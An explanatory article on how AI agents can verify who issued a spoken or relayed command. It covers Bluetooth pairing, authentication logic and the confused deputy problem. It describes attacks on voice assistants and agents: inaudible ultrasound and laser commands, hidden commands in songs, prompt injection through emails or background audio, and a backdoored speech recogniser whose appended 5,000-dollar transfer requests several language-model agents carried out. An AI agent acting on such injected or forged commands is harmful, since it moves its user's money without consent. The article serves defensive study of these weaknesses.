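# Verifying where a command came from before an AI agent acts on it

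## How a command travels from a person to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending messages, paying bills or running programs. A command is any input that the agent treats as its user's instruction. Users type commands, speak them into earbuds or glasses, send them through chat apps and pass them on from other devices they own. Somebody else may be able to insert a command that looks like the user's on each of these routes. Command provenance is the evidence of who issued a command, through which device and channel, and whether anyone altered it on the way.

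How much of that evidence an agent needs depends on the command. A stranger who skips a song on someone's phone does little harm. Making a payment, deleting files and writing to an employer are consequential actions because they are expensive, hard to undo or harmful to others if the command was false.

Suppose a person wearing earbuds says "pay Lee's invoice". The invoice is for 900 euros. The earbuds connect wirelessly to a phone running an agent that can read the wearer's email and transfer money from the wearer's bank account.

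### Six steps from speech to payment

1. The person speaks. Anyone within range of the microphone can say the same words, and so can a loudspeaker. Software could check whether the voice matches the owner's and whether a living person is producing it.
2. The accessory records. An accessory is a device such as earbuds, glasses or a speaker that connects to a phone or computer. Its firmware, the software built into it, controls what the microphone picks up and what the accessory sends on. The possible check here is attestation, a signed statement by which a device proves what model it is or what software it runs.
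3. The wireless link carries the sound to the host, the phone or computer to which the accessory is connected. The host can check that the sender holds a secret key from an earlier setup, and in some cases that nobody changed the data in flight.
4. The host labels the sound as the user's. Usually it turns the speech into text and hands the text to the agent as something the user said. The label could hold more than that: which microphone the sound came from, say, and whether the phone was locked at the time.
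5. The agent interprets the command alongside other content. To find the invoice it opens Lee's email, and the text of the email enters the same working context as the wearer's words. A check at this point would trace each detail of the planned payment to its source.
6. A tool acts. The banking tool sends 900 euros to an account number. Before it does, it could ask the wearer to approve that payee and that amount.

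The three-word spoken command includes neither the amount nor the account number. The agent takes both from the invoice, which Lee or someone posing as Lee wrote, so even a perfect voice check would not establish whose account receives the money.

Evidence also gets lost along the way. The banking tool receives a payee and an amount, not the audio. If the host drops the fact that the words came through the earbuds rather than the phone's own microphone, no later step can recover it.

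### Five questions about one command

It is easy to take the answer to one of the following questions for the answer to another:

- Which device sent this?
- Is the software on that device genuine?
- Who is the person?
- Did that person intend this action?
- Is the message fresh, or is it a replay of an old one?

Someone who picks up the owner's earbuds from a café table has the right device and genuine software but is the wrong person. Earbuds with altered firmware still hold their old key, so they pass as the right device even though their software may send sound that nobody spoke. If the wearer says "pay Lee's invoice" to remind a colleague across the desk, the device, software and voice are all genuine, but it would be a mistake for the agent to pay. It would also be a mistake to pay a different Lee from the one the wearer meant. A recording of last month's command contains the owner's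 voice and reflects what the owner wanted then, but it doesn't authorize a second payment.

Bluetooth, the short-range radio standard that links most earbuds to phones, mainly verifies the device. The *Guide to Bluetooth Security* (Padgette, Bahr and colleagues, 2017), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that Bluetooth has no native user authentication, though an application can add it. The guide, which covers Bluetooth up to version 4.2, also lists audit and non-repudiation (proof that a sender cannot later deny) among the services that the standard does not itself provide.

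### Bluetooth pairing

During pairing, two devices agree on a secret key so that they can recognise each other later. An accessory should accept a new host only in pairing mode, which the owner normally starts by pressing a button.

Modern devices create the secret using a key agreement called elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. The phone and the earbuds start from the same public point G on a curve. The phone picks a private number a and sends the product aG, and the earbuds pick a private number b and send bG. Each device multiplies what it received by its own private number, so both arrive at abG. An eavesdropper who recorded the exchange would have aG and bG but no feasible way to compute abG from them. In Bluetooth Classic, the branch of the standard that usually carries audio, the devices derive a link key from this shared value, store it, and use it to authenticate each other from then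 on.

An active attacker is harder to stop than an eavesdropper. An interceptor can sit between the two devices, run one key agreement with the phone and another with the earbuds, and relay the traffic. Both devices then complete the procedure normally, but each shares a key with the interceptor. Neither can detect this from the key agreement alone, because a value like aG doesn't identify the device that sent it.

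Number comparison lets the user detect an interceptor. Each device displays a six-digit number, and the user confirms that the two match. As Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues explain in *One Tap to Hijack Them All*, the numbers are derived from the key agreement, so two devices that have each dealt with an interceptor will show different numbers, apart from a one-in-a-million chance of a match. Reading the number over the user's shoulder does not help an attacker, because the link key is not derived from it. The method does rely on the user understanding it. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich found that an interceptor can succeed if the user mistakes the number for a passkey and types it into the other device. The Bluetooth SIG, the industry body behind the standard, has acknowledged this flaw. The attack involves two pairing methods, whereas earlier analyses had often examined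 one at a time, as Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*.

For devices without a display, such as earbuds, the standard provides a method called "Just Works", which runs in the same way except that nobody sees or compares a number. The user just accepts the connection. Key agreement still protects against a passive listener, but an interceptor who is present during pairing goes unnoticed, so NIST classes the resulting link key as unauthenticated. The Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security and Privacy Best Practices Guide* (2023) lists "Just Works" among common misperceptions and explains that it is secure only if nobody else is around during pairing. That is probably good enough for someone pairing new earbuds at home. The standard also has an out-of-band method, in which the devices exchange the critical values over a second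 connection, such as a short-range tap, but both devices must support it.

After pairing, the phone uses the link key to verify the earbuds when they reconnect. It sends them a random 128-bit number, called the challenge. The earbuds combine the challenge with the link key and Bluetooth address data, and return 32 bits of the result. The phone does the same computation and checks that the results match. The link key is never transmitted, and because the challenge is new each time, replaying a recorded response fails. Devices that support the newer form of this procedure always check each other, while the older form also allows one-way checks.

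This confirms that the connection is fresh, but someone could still play an old recording of the wearer's voice next to the microphone, and the phone would receive it over that connection. Also, even under the strongest encryption that the NIST guide describes, the packets that Bluetooth uses for live call audio carry no integrity check, whereas ordinary data packets carry a four-byte one.

The device's identity therefore depends entirely on the link key staying secret. Anyone who copies the key can impersonate the earbuds, as security researchers have done with real headphones. The owner would have little reason to suspect anything. Insinuator's *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*, a report on that research, notes that people pair a device once, usually long ago, that it then reconnects silently and automatically, and that everyone assumes a device that reconnects is legitimate.

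What a connected accessory may then do depends on its profiles, each of which is a defined interface for one kind of use. One profile streams music. Another, specified in the Bluetooth SIG's *Hands-Free Profile 1.8*, covers voice connections and lets a headset control the phone remotely. The headset can place and accept calls and start the phone's voice assistant, which may then send messages, depending on the phone's settings. The Hands-Free options in Google's Fuchsia operating system include a switch for controlling the device's functions by voice command. By default, Bluetooth gives a trusted device, one with a fixed relationship to the host, access to all services. A host can set narrower rules, and the Bluetooth SIG recommends separate permissions for profiles that offer control over a device's behaviour. Most people pair earbuds to hear music, and I doubt many of them think of pairing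 as giving the earbuds control over the phone.

### For whom does a channel speak?

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a precise way to describe the gap between "the earbuds sent this" and "the wearer said this". It sets out a theory for networks in which a request passes through several machines before it reaches the one that must decide on it. The paper calls any source of requests a principal. People, machines and programs are principals, and so are channels, such as a wire, a network connection or an encryption key. In this theory, only a channel can deliver a statement to a computer directly. A person's words arrive through a keyboard, or through a microphone and a radio link, and the receiving computer has to work out from the channel who they came from.

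The tool for doing so is a relation between principals. A speaks for B, which the theory writes as A ⇒ B, if a statement by A justifies the conclusion that B makes the same statement:

If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

The relation is transitive, so it forms chains. Let K be the link key, E the earbuds, U the user and s the statement "pay Lee's invoice". The phone starts with "K says s". To derive "U says s", it needs two premises, K ⇒ E and E ⇒ U.

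Pairing supplies the premise K ⇒ E, provided the key has stayed secret. In the theory, a shared key speaks for the set of principals that know it, which here means the phone, the earbuds and anyone who has obtained a copy. The phone can rule itself out, which leaves only the earbuds if nobody else has the key.

No cryptography supports E ⇒ U, the claim that the earbuds speak for the wearer. The earbuds pass on whatever voice reaches the microphone. According to Lampson and colleagues, the only reason to believe that a channel speaks for someone is that this person, or somebody who already speaks for them, says so. They call this a handoff. The wearer made a handoff of a kind by pressing the pairing button and accepting the earbuds on the phone, but its extent is unclear. A full handoff means that whatever E says, U says. The paper also allows a qualified handoff, which covers only certain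 statements, such as requests to read a file. The earbuds could then speak for the wearer about volume and phone calls but not about payments, which is much closer to what most people have in mind when they pair a headset.

The theory also has a notation for hearsay, in which "A | B says s" means that A quotes B as saying s. B may never have said it, because A "could be mistaken or lying". Earbuds that relay a voice are quoting it, so an accurate record of the command would be that the phone quotes the earbuds, which quote some voice, as saying "pay Lee's invoice". The agent typically gets "the user says: pay Lee's invoice" instead. The labelling step has removed both layers of quotation without a premise to justify either removal. An agent that received the full chain could apply a stricter rule to a voice from the earbuds than to a tap on the unlocked screen.

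A tool could also require two principals to issue the same command. The compound principal A ∧ B says s only if A says s and B says s. A banking tool whose rule names "earbuds and unlocked screen" would refuse a payment command that came only from the earbuds, so no fault in the earbuds alone could authorize a payment.

To address whether software is genuine, the paper lets a machine make statements in a role, and the role can be a program. The machine identifies the program by its digest, a short value computed from the program's text that is, for practical purposes, different for every different text. A statement then comes from "E running firmware D" instead of from E. This has the same structure as attestation and the same weakness, since the receiver has to trust the part of the machine that reports the digest.

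The formal theory largely excludes freshness, which is handled informally by giving each premise a lifetime. A conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise. In the system built on the theory, a workstation lost the ability to act for a user within 30 minutes of logout. A Bluetooth link key has no comparable limit in ordinary use, so a phone may accept a headset today because someone pressed a button three years ago. The theory also does not cover intention. It can establish that the wearer said "pay Lee's invoice", but not that the wearer meant it as a command to the agent, since the wearer may have been talking to a colleague.

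### The confused deputy

Even if every premise holds, and the wearer said the words and meant them, the payment can still go wrong when the agent opens the email, because the agent is then reading a stranger's text while it has the wearer's authority over the bank account.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this pattern, from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered a compiler, which translates users' programs into a form the machine can run. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept a statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write to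 that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no authority over that file, but the compiler did and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy argues that the compiler carried authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given action. He finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could refuse certain file names, but the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and someone would have to revise the list whenever the directory changed. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications turned out to need more than two.

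Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give, and the compiler would never have to determine whose authority applies.

An agent that pays invoices is also a deputy, and it is more exposed than the compiler, which at least received the file name in a separate slot. An agent built on a language model reads the wearer's command and Lee's email as one body of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a company that sells security software, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and proposes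 capabilities as the answer. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions.

That requirement is hard to apply to the 900 euros, because the wearer wants the agent to read the invoice, so the email has to have some influence. A capability could still limit the agent, for example to one transfer of at most 900 euros to the account that the wearer has already saved for Lee. If the invoice names a different account, the transfer fails. If the wearer has never paid Lee before and so has no saved account, the agent has to take the account number from the email or ask the wearer for it.

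## Spoken commands and the identity of the speaker

Before an agent can look up Lee's account number, the wearer's phone has to accept a sound as a command. Voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google's Gemini apply up to three checks at that point. They wait for a wake word, some compare the voice with a stored sample, and they require an unlocked phone for certain requests.

### What the three checks cover

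A wake word is a fixed phrase, such as "Hey Siri", that switches an assistant from waiting to taking commands. In Apple's design, a low-power program continuously analyses the microphone signal and passes likely matches to more precise programs. Because the phrase is public, its use does not show who spoke. Some assistants also start without it. According to Android Authority's *Gemini is spooking Google Maps' users by chiming in on chats uninvited* (2026), Gemini answered nearby conversations for some people who had turned off standard wake-word detection. The cause may have been a hands-free setting that is on by default in the driving modes of Google Maps and Waze.

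Voice matching starts with enrolment, in which the owner says a few sample phrases and software builds a statistical model of their voice. The system then accepts an utterance if its similarity to the model exceeds a threshold. As Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* describes, a stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but rejects the owner more often. Owners notice every rejection but rarely notice an impostor, which probably pushes companies to set a lenient threshold.

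The voice match may also cover only part of the sentence. Apple's speaker check applies to the stretch of sound that contains the trigger words. A separate program analyses the whole utterance, but it does so to catch false triggers, not to identify the speaker. In "Hey Siri, pay Lee's invoice", the voice match therefore covers only "Hey Siri". Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *Light Commands*, using Apple and Android phones that had learned a woman's voice. The phones carried out the command when the wake word was in her voice and the rest was in a man's.

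Google presents Voice Match mainly as a way to tell household members apart and personalise answers. A speaker running Google Assistant treats an unrecognised voice as a guest and withholds personal results. As of July 2024, Google's help page warned that someone with a voice like the owner's might still be able to send an email, for example. In the 2020 tests, shared Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases by unknown voices but let those voices unlock doors. Sugawara and colleagues suspected that the speakers refused the purchases only because they could not tell which account to bill.

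An unlocked phone shows that someone entered the code or passed a face check earlier. It is weak evidence of who is speaking ten minutes later. Assistants also differ in which commands they accept on a locked phone, especially when someone activates them through a headset.

The three checks can all succeed without the owner speaking. If the phone is unlocked, anyone can play a recording of the owner's "Hey Siri" and then speak the rest of the command themselves. None of the checks verifies that the owner spoke those words at that time.

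### Commands that nobody spoke

In 2017 a group at Zhejiang University in China controlled phones with sound too high for people to hear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploited an imperfection in microphones. An ideal microphone turns a sound s into a proportional electrical signal. A real one adds a small term that depends on the square of the sound, so its output is roughly

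As + Bs²,

where A and B are constants of the hardware. Squaring a mixture of two tones creates, among other things, a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Ultrasound at 30 and 32 kilohertz thus leaves a trace at 2 kilohertz, well inside the range of speech. Phones do filter out frequencies above the audible range, but the filter comes after the microphone. By then the new tone already exists, and the filter lets it through.

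Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems. The inaudible commands worked from at most 175 centimetres away, and some phones responded only from a few centimetres. The commands started a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. In another test, the group enrolled one synthetic voice in Siri and then tried 89 others. Thirty-five of them woke the assistant, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake. Because the enrolled voice was synthetic, the wake result is not an estimate for human owners, but the command result is further evidence that Siri did not check the speaker after the wake word.

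Sugawara and colleagues found that the microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to a laser of varying brightness as if it were sound, so a beam whose brightness follows the pattern of a spoken command produces the same electrical signal as the command. All 17 devices they tested accepted commands this way. Two smart speakers did so from 110 metres, the full length of the corridor available. Owners of smart speakers had relied on walls and windows to keep strangers from giving commands, but another test reached a Google Home through a closed double-pane window from a bell tower 75 metres away. Phones and tablets had shorter ranges, between 5 and 20 metres. Every device had several microphones and the laser hit only one, so comparing their signals would have exposed the false command, but no device did this.

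*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Amazon Echo Dot obeyed commands played through its own loudspeaker, whether the audio came from a radio stream or a phone connected over Bluetooth. The Echo normally turns its volume down when it detects the wake word, which garbled longer commands, but a second flaw kept the volume up. When the attack used this flaw, the commands switched off lights in 93% of attempts, called a chosen phone number in 73%, changed a linked calendar in 88% and bought items on Amazon in 100%.

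The researchers also visited three households that owned an Echo and replaced it with their own device. They connected to the device over Bluetooth in 25 seconds on average, without a PIN and without anyone noticing. Everyone in the same room heard the spoken commands, but nobody in a non-adjacent room did. When the researchers later had a malicious application pose as Alexa, participants noticed slow and wrong answers but attributed them to a bug, and only one participant restarted the device.

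Much less has been published about repairs than about flaws. Amazon rated the Echo flaws as medium severity and, in November 2021, was still working on fixes that it hoped to have ready in December. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple and other manufacturers before publication. They proposed a barrier to keep light off the microphone and a comparison between microphones, but left both for future work. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, reports with some scepticism that they had seen no sign of malicious use. All of these attacks require the attacker to be close by, to have a clear line of sight, or to get the owner to open a malicious application. They matter for an agent mostly because they show what the assistant failed to check, and the same omission is more expensive when an agent can move 900 euros.

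### Cloned voices and hidden instructions

Voice matching was a weak barrier even before good voice cloning. Sugawara and colleagues searched only the 18 English voices of an online text-to-speech service and found one that passed as the enrolled woman on each of their four phones and tablets. Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, got past Google's Trusted Voice feature within five attempts just by imitating the owner, even when the imitator and owner were of different genders.

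Cloning software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, give indirect evidence of how close the copies are. They trained a speech recogniser to react to one actor's voice. After training on two minutes of genuine recordings, it reacted to 72.6% of new genuine clips. When they added 18 minutes of cloned speech to the training data, the rate rose to 90.2%, so what the model learned from the clone carried over to the real voice. The study did not test a commercial voice match. It also found that cloned and genuine speech formed separate clusters inside the trained model, so software that looks for the difference may well find it. A voice match, however, only measures similarity to the owner's voice, which a clone is made to imitate.

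Attackers can also hide a command in other audio. Kingsley describes the main experiments, from 2018 and 2019. In CommanderSong, researchers hid commands in more than 200 songs, and the speech system Kaldi recognised all of them when it received the songs as files. When the songs were played through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a phone's microphone, the recognition rate was still up to 96%, and none of 204 listeners identified the commands. A group at Ruhr University Bochum kept its changes to the audio below the threshold of hearing and had a success rate of up to 98%, but only when the files were fed directly to a program whose workings the group knew.

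Hidden commands worked less often on commercial devices in a room. Esposito and colleagues played them through an Echo's own speaker, and at the best setting no more than 2% of the samples led to a completed command. The samples that worked succeeded again only about 15% of the time.

These experiments targeted recognisers that turn speech into text. Many assistants still use one and pass the transcript to a language model. Newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, take in the audio directly and can answer or call a tool without first producing a transcript. A sentence in a video playing behind the wearer then enters the model's context along with the wearer's own words, much as the text of Lee's email does. If the model follows that sentence, this is a prompt injection by sound, and there may be no transcript to inspect afterwards. Krčo and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lin and colleagues,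 in which audio language models that had been tampered with in training responded to added noise or a changed speaking rate. The 2018 success rates are weak evidence of how often an untampered 2026 model would follow a hidden instruction, because the models and their training differ so much.

### VAuth: evidence from the wearer's body

Speaking makes the skin of the face, throat and chest vibrate, which a wearable can detect but a microphone across the room cannot. A loudspeaker playing the same words does not cause these vibrations. Feng and colleagues used this difference to build VAuth, which puts an accelerometer, a small movement sensor, in earbuds, glasses or a necklace so that it touches the wearer's skin. When the assistant detects its wake word, VAuth compares the vibrations from the wearable with the sound from the phone's microphone and blocks the command unless they match.

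The comparison runs in several steps:

1. VAuth filters out slow movements such as walking and breathing, brings both signals to the same sampling rate and lines them up in time.
2. It finds the stretches in which the body was vibrating and deletes the rest of the microphone signal. Anything that a loudspeaker says while the wearer is silent disappears here.
3. It examines the remaining stretches one at a time. It drops those shorter than 20 milliseconds, those whose pitch lies outside the human range of 80 to 333 hertz, and those in which the pitch pulses of the two signals differ by more than 25% on average.
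4. It compares what is left as a whole, and a trained classifier decides whether the signals match.

The measure of similarity in the last step is the normalised cross-correlation. If f is the vibration signal and g the microphone signal,

h(t) = (f ⋆ g)(t) / √(‖f‖ · ‖g‖).

The operation ⋆ shifts one signal against the other by a time t, multiplies them point by point and adds up the products. Dividing by the square root of the two energies, ‖f‖ and ‖g‖, removes the effect of loudness, so h always lies between −1 and 1. For two recordings of the same utterance, h has a clear peak. Feng and colleagues trained the classifier once, on 44 English speech sounds from one person, and new users do not have to enrol.

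Eighteen people then spoke 30 commands each with the sensor in each of the three positions, once standing still and once jogging. VAuth accepted more than 97% of genuine commands on average. To measure false matches, the researchers compared the vibrations of one command with the recording of a different command by the same person. For people standing still, VAuth wrongly accepted 0.09% of these pairs. Jogging did not reduce accuracy. The worst results came from two people who spoke softly while wearing the necklace. Results were also good for four native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Persian, except when the Korean speaker wore the glasses.

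Feng and colleagues also derived a bound on false matches. Suppose that a command contains n speech sounds, that none of them matches the vibrations, and that μ is the average similarity between non-matching sounds. If VAuth accepts whenever the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ, which is greater than μ, the probability of a false match is at most

e^(−2n(θ − μ)²).

The bound falls exponentially as the command gets longer. With an illustrative gap of 0.3 between θ and μ, it is 58% for the three sounds of "yes", 17% for ten sounds (about the length of "Pay Lee's invoice"), and less than 0.1% for forty. The measured error rates were far lower, so the bound is loose. It also treats the sounds as independent, which is only roughly true of speech. Still, it suggests that a one-word spoken approval is the hardest case for this kind of check.

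In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, VAuth provides fresh evidence with each sentence for E ⇒ U, the premise that the earbuds speak for the wearer. Replaying an old recording fails because the wearer's throat is not moving in step with it. In the tests, sounds that people did not make never matched the vibrations of a silent wearer. To imitate attacks with distorted speech, the researchers also rebuilt commands from the features that speech recognisers use. The rebuilt sound failed to match the original speaker's vibrations in 99% of 3,240 comparisons. The researchers concede an exception for very loud sound aimed at the sensor from within 30 centimetres, which can shake the accelerometer directly.

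VAuth's evidence is only as reliable as the wearable. Feng and colleagues assume that the device is trustworthy, that the owner does not lend it to anyone, and that its connection to the phone is encrypted. VAuth does not recognise voices, so a stranger wearing the owner's earbuds would pass, because the vibrations from the stranger's skin would match their speech. Altered firmware, or someone with a stolen link key, could report vibrations that never happened. If the earbuds also supply the microphone signal, the two signals no longer come from independent devices. VAuth therefore supplements pairing and attestation but does not replace them.

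It is unclear how many people would wear such a sensor. In a survey of 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, 86% considered the assistants secure before reading about the attacks. After reading about them, 70% were willing to wear at least one version of VAuth. Earbuds were the most popular choice, with 48% in favour.

### Liveness tests without a sensor on the skin

A liveness test checks for signs that a living person is producing the sound now. It costs less than VAuth if it can use the device's existing microphones. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a 2021 defence against inaudible commands. EarArray recognises ultrasound because it fades faster than audible sound as it travels. It detected 99.0% of inaudible commands and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. A cloned voice played through a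 loudspeaker is ordinary audible sound, so it does not show the rapid fading that EarArray relies on.

Comparing the signals from several microphones would catch a narrow laser beam that reaches only one of them. But Sugawara and colleagues warn that a wider beam could cover them all, and they showed that such a beam can carry commands over about 10 metres. They also suggest that the assistant ask a simple random question before it acts. An attacker behind a window cannot hear the question, but someone in the room can, and so could a program with a cloned voice.

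The 2020 tests cast doubt on spoken PINs as a safeguard for dangerous commands. Anyone within earshot can learn a PIN when the owner says it. One popular smart lock also set no limit on wrong guesses, so the researchers' program eventually found the code and opened the door. Alexa's own PIN check, by contrast, stopped after three wrong guesses.

### When the right person is speaking

All the defences so far try to establish that the owner is speaking. Krčo and colleagues studied a case in which the owner is speaking, live and intentionally, but the agent still receives a false command because somebody tampered with the speech recogniser before the owner ever used it.

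The attack is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model produce an output chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors mostly needed an added trigger, such as a particular noise, which the attacker had to get to the victim's microphone. Here the trigger is the victim's natural voice. The attacker needs some recordings of the victim and access to the model while it is being adapted for its final use, which an insider or a dishonest supplier could have. After that, the attacker doesn't have to do anything, and other users get normal transcripts.

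In the first experiment, the tampered model was meant to replace whatever the target said with a fixed phrase. For one actor's voice, this worked on 90.2% of unseen clips with Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and on 97.0% with NVIDIA's Parakeet. Clips of other people falsely triggered the attack 1.7% of the time on Whisper-medium and never on Parakeet. For four other well-known voices, the success rate on Whisper-medium was only 49.9% to 67.7%. Limiting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone line cut the success rate for the first voice to 53.2%.

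A second version kept the sentence but added or removed a negation, so that "don't pay Lee's invoice" could reach the agent as "do pay Lee's invoice". It succeeded in 35.0% of suitable clips. It also made the recogniser noticeably worse for everyone, which might lead to its detection.

The third version appended a request for a 5,000-dollar bank transfer to what the target had said. The compromised Whisper-medium did so for 93.2% of the target's clips. Krčo and colleagues then passed a sample of these transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 47.9% of cases with Claude Haiku, 57.3% with GPT-4o, 70.8% with Claude Sonnet and 82.3% with Claude Opus. If the sample was typical, between 45% and 77% of the target's utterances would have ended in a fraudulent transfer, depending on the model. The request arrived in the user's message, where the user's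 wishes normally appear, so training a model to distrust outside documents such as emails would probably not have helped much.

VAuth would also accept such a command, because it compares the vibrations of the speaker's body with the sound at the microphone, and the false words appear only later, in the text.

Further training on clean speech is the most effective remedy that Krčo and colleagues tested. For Whisper-medium, it reduced activation to 2.3% or less, even when the training data did not include the target. For the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, training on one ordinary dataset lowered activation only from 46.5% to 32.5% on average. Disguising the speaker's voice before recognition also worked at first, but activation rose again to between 52.6% and 99.1% when the attacker included disguised speech in the training. Someone who only installs a finished speech model cannot easily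 retrain it. A second recogniser from an independent supplier would probably expose an added sentence, since the two transcripts would disagree. A screen showing the payee and the amount would let the wearer see 5,000 dollars where there should be 900 euros.

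## Google Fast Pair and pairing without the owner's consent

VAuth works only if the earbuds are trustworthy. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium found that a stranger could connect to many popular earbuds and headphones from across a room without the owner's consent. This was possible because manufacturers had left out a check when they implemented Google Fast Pair, a service that connects accessories to a phone with one tap.

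### What Fast Pair adds to Bluetooth

Google introduced Fast Pair in 2017. It keeps the Bluetooth pairing procedure and automates the steps users would otherwise do by hand.

1. The owner puts the earbuds into pairing mode, and they begin to broadcast a number that identifies their model.
2. Phones nearby detect the broadcast and show a prompt. If the owner taps it, the phone fetches the public key for that model from Google.
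3. The phone and the earbuds run a key agreement over Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power branch of the standard. This gives them a session key that protects the messages that follow.
4. Ordinary Bluetooth pairing starts, with number comparison. The devices exchange their six-digit numbers under the session key and compare them automatically, so the user doesn't have to read anything.
5. The phone stores an account key on the earbuds. This is a random 128-bit secret that the owner's other devices share through the same Google account.

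Unlike the "Just Works" method, this reveals an interceptor. The phone also gets some evidence of the earbuds' model, since only accessories of that model should hold the private key that matches the public one.

The earbuds get no such evidence about the phone, because any phone can fetch the public key and complete the key agreement. If a stranger's phone does so, the number comparison still succeeds, because the stranger is at one end of the connection, not intercepting it.

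Fast Pair therefore depends on the earbuds ignoring pairing requests from unknown phones unless the earbuds are in pairing mode, while a phone that holds the account key may connect at any time. Duttagupta and colleagues at KU Leuven call this rule the pairing state predicate.

Earbuds cannot enforce the rule by switching Fast Pair off between pairings, because the owner's tablet has to be able to connect with the account key when nobody has pressed the button. Duttagupta, Antonijević and colleagues explain in *WhisperPair* that the service is therefore always available. The firmware receives requests from strangers and from the owner's devices through the same service, and has to tell them apart.

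In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, earbuds that pair without a button press accept a handoff that the owner never made.

### The test of 25 accessories

The KU Leuven group tested 25 certified accessories from 16 vendors, containing 17 different Bluetooth chips. They connected each accessory to an ordinary Android phone, left pairing mode off and tried to pair from a computer it had never paired with. This worked on 17 of the 25. The researchers named the attack WhisperPair, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-36911 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

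The accessory had to be switched on and within Bluetooth range, but its owner did not have to do anything. The researchers ran the takeover five times on each vulnerable model at 14 metres, the length of their test hall. The median takeover took about 10 seconds. Shorter distances gave the same times and success rates.

After connecting, Duttagupta and colleagues could play sound and record. They report reaching the microphone on all 17 devices, although their results table marks two, both portable speakers, as having no microphone function. In either case, no accessory that let a stranger pair blocked access to its microphone.

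Price did not predict which products would fail. Sony's flagship WH-1000XM6 headphones were vulnerable to every attack, while HP's Poly VFree 60 earbuds, at less than half the price, resisted them all. The chip was a better predictor, since six of the eight accessories that passed use Qualcomm chips. But the HP earbuds use the same Qualcomm chip as a pair of JBL headphones that failed, and only one of two JBL speakers that share another maker's chip failed. To determine whether the wearer's earbuds follow the rule, a phone would need to identify their firmware as well as their brand and chip.

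The researchers chose the devices for variety, so the 68% failure rate is not an estimate for all Fast Pair products. Their figure of "hundreds of millions" of affected users is an extrapolation from how often manufacturers reuse the same software. Ten of the 16 brands had at least one model that failed, which rules out an isolated mistake.

Two further tests help explain what kind of mistake it was. The first checked whether accessories verify that a phone's public key is a valid point on the agreed curve. This step is easy to overlook, and skipping it can expose a device's secrets. All 25 accessories performed it correctly. Presumably most manufacturers got that check from a ready-made cryptographic library, but such a library can't detect whether someone has pressed a button on the earbuds.

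The second test checked whether accessories reject repeated messages, which they can recognise by the random number in each Fast Pair message. Some accessories accepted repeats, a few of them even over a new connection. The exact number is unclear because the paper gives a total of 17 but divides it into two groups of six, which makes only 12. Accepting a repeat within one connection does not strictly break the specification, which lets manufacturers change the accessory's Bluetooth address between requests instead of having it remember old numbers.

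### What a stranger can do with someone's earbuds

A stranger who takes over the earbuds this way gets a new link key. The key that the earbuds share with the owner's phone stays secret, so the stranger cannot use WhisperPair to pose as the earbuds and send the phone "pay Lee's invoice". In the notation of the first section, the phone's premise K ⇒ E still holds.

The damage occurs in the opposite direction, from the agent to the wearer. Duttagupta and colleagues point out that a voice in someone's own earbuds seems legitimate, and a short prompt during a call could get the wearer to approve a login request or ring someone back. If the wearer hears "Lee's invoice is 900 euros, shall I pay it?", the question may have come from the agent or from another host. An agent that asks for approval only by voice therefore relies on the earbuds for both the question and the answer.

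The wearer is unlikely to notice. Most of the devices make a brief sound when a new host connects, and the interruption looks like an ordinary dropped connection. Some earbuds support several hosts at once and may stay connected to the owner's phone throughout. The flaw also affects iPhone owners, because it is in the earbuds, where Fast Pair can't be turned off.

iPhone owners are in fact more exposed to one consequence. Some accessories support Find Hub, Google's network for finding lost devices, in which passing Android phones report an accessory's location to its owner. The accessory regards whoever stored the first account key as its owner, until someone resets it to factory settings. An Android phone stores a key automatically when it pairs. An iPhone does not, so the position of owner stays vacant, and a stranger who connects can fill it. The researchers managed this with every vulnerable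 model they tested that supported Find Hub.

In one trial, the researchers took over the Pixel Buds Pro 2 of a consenting iPhone user and linked them to another Google account. The earbuds' location appeared on that account immediately. The iPhone warned of an unknown tracker only after about 48 hours, by which time the earbuds had logged movements across several cities. The warning showed the user's own earbuds, which many people would probably take for a glitch.

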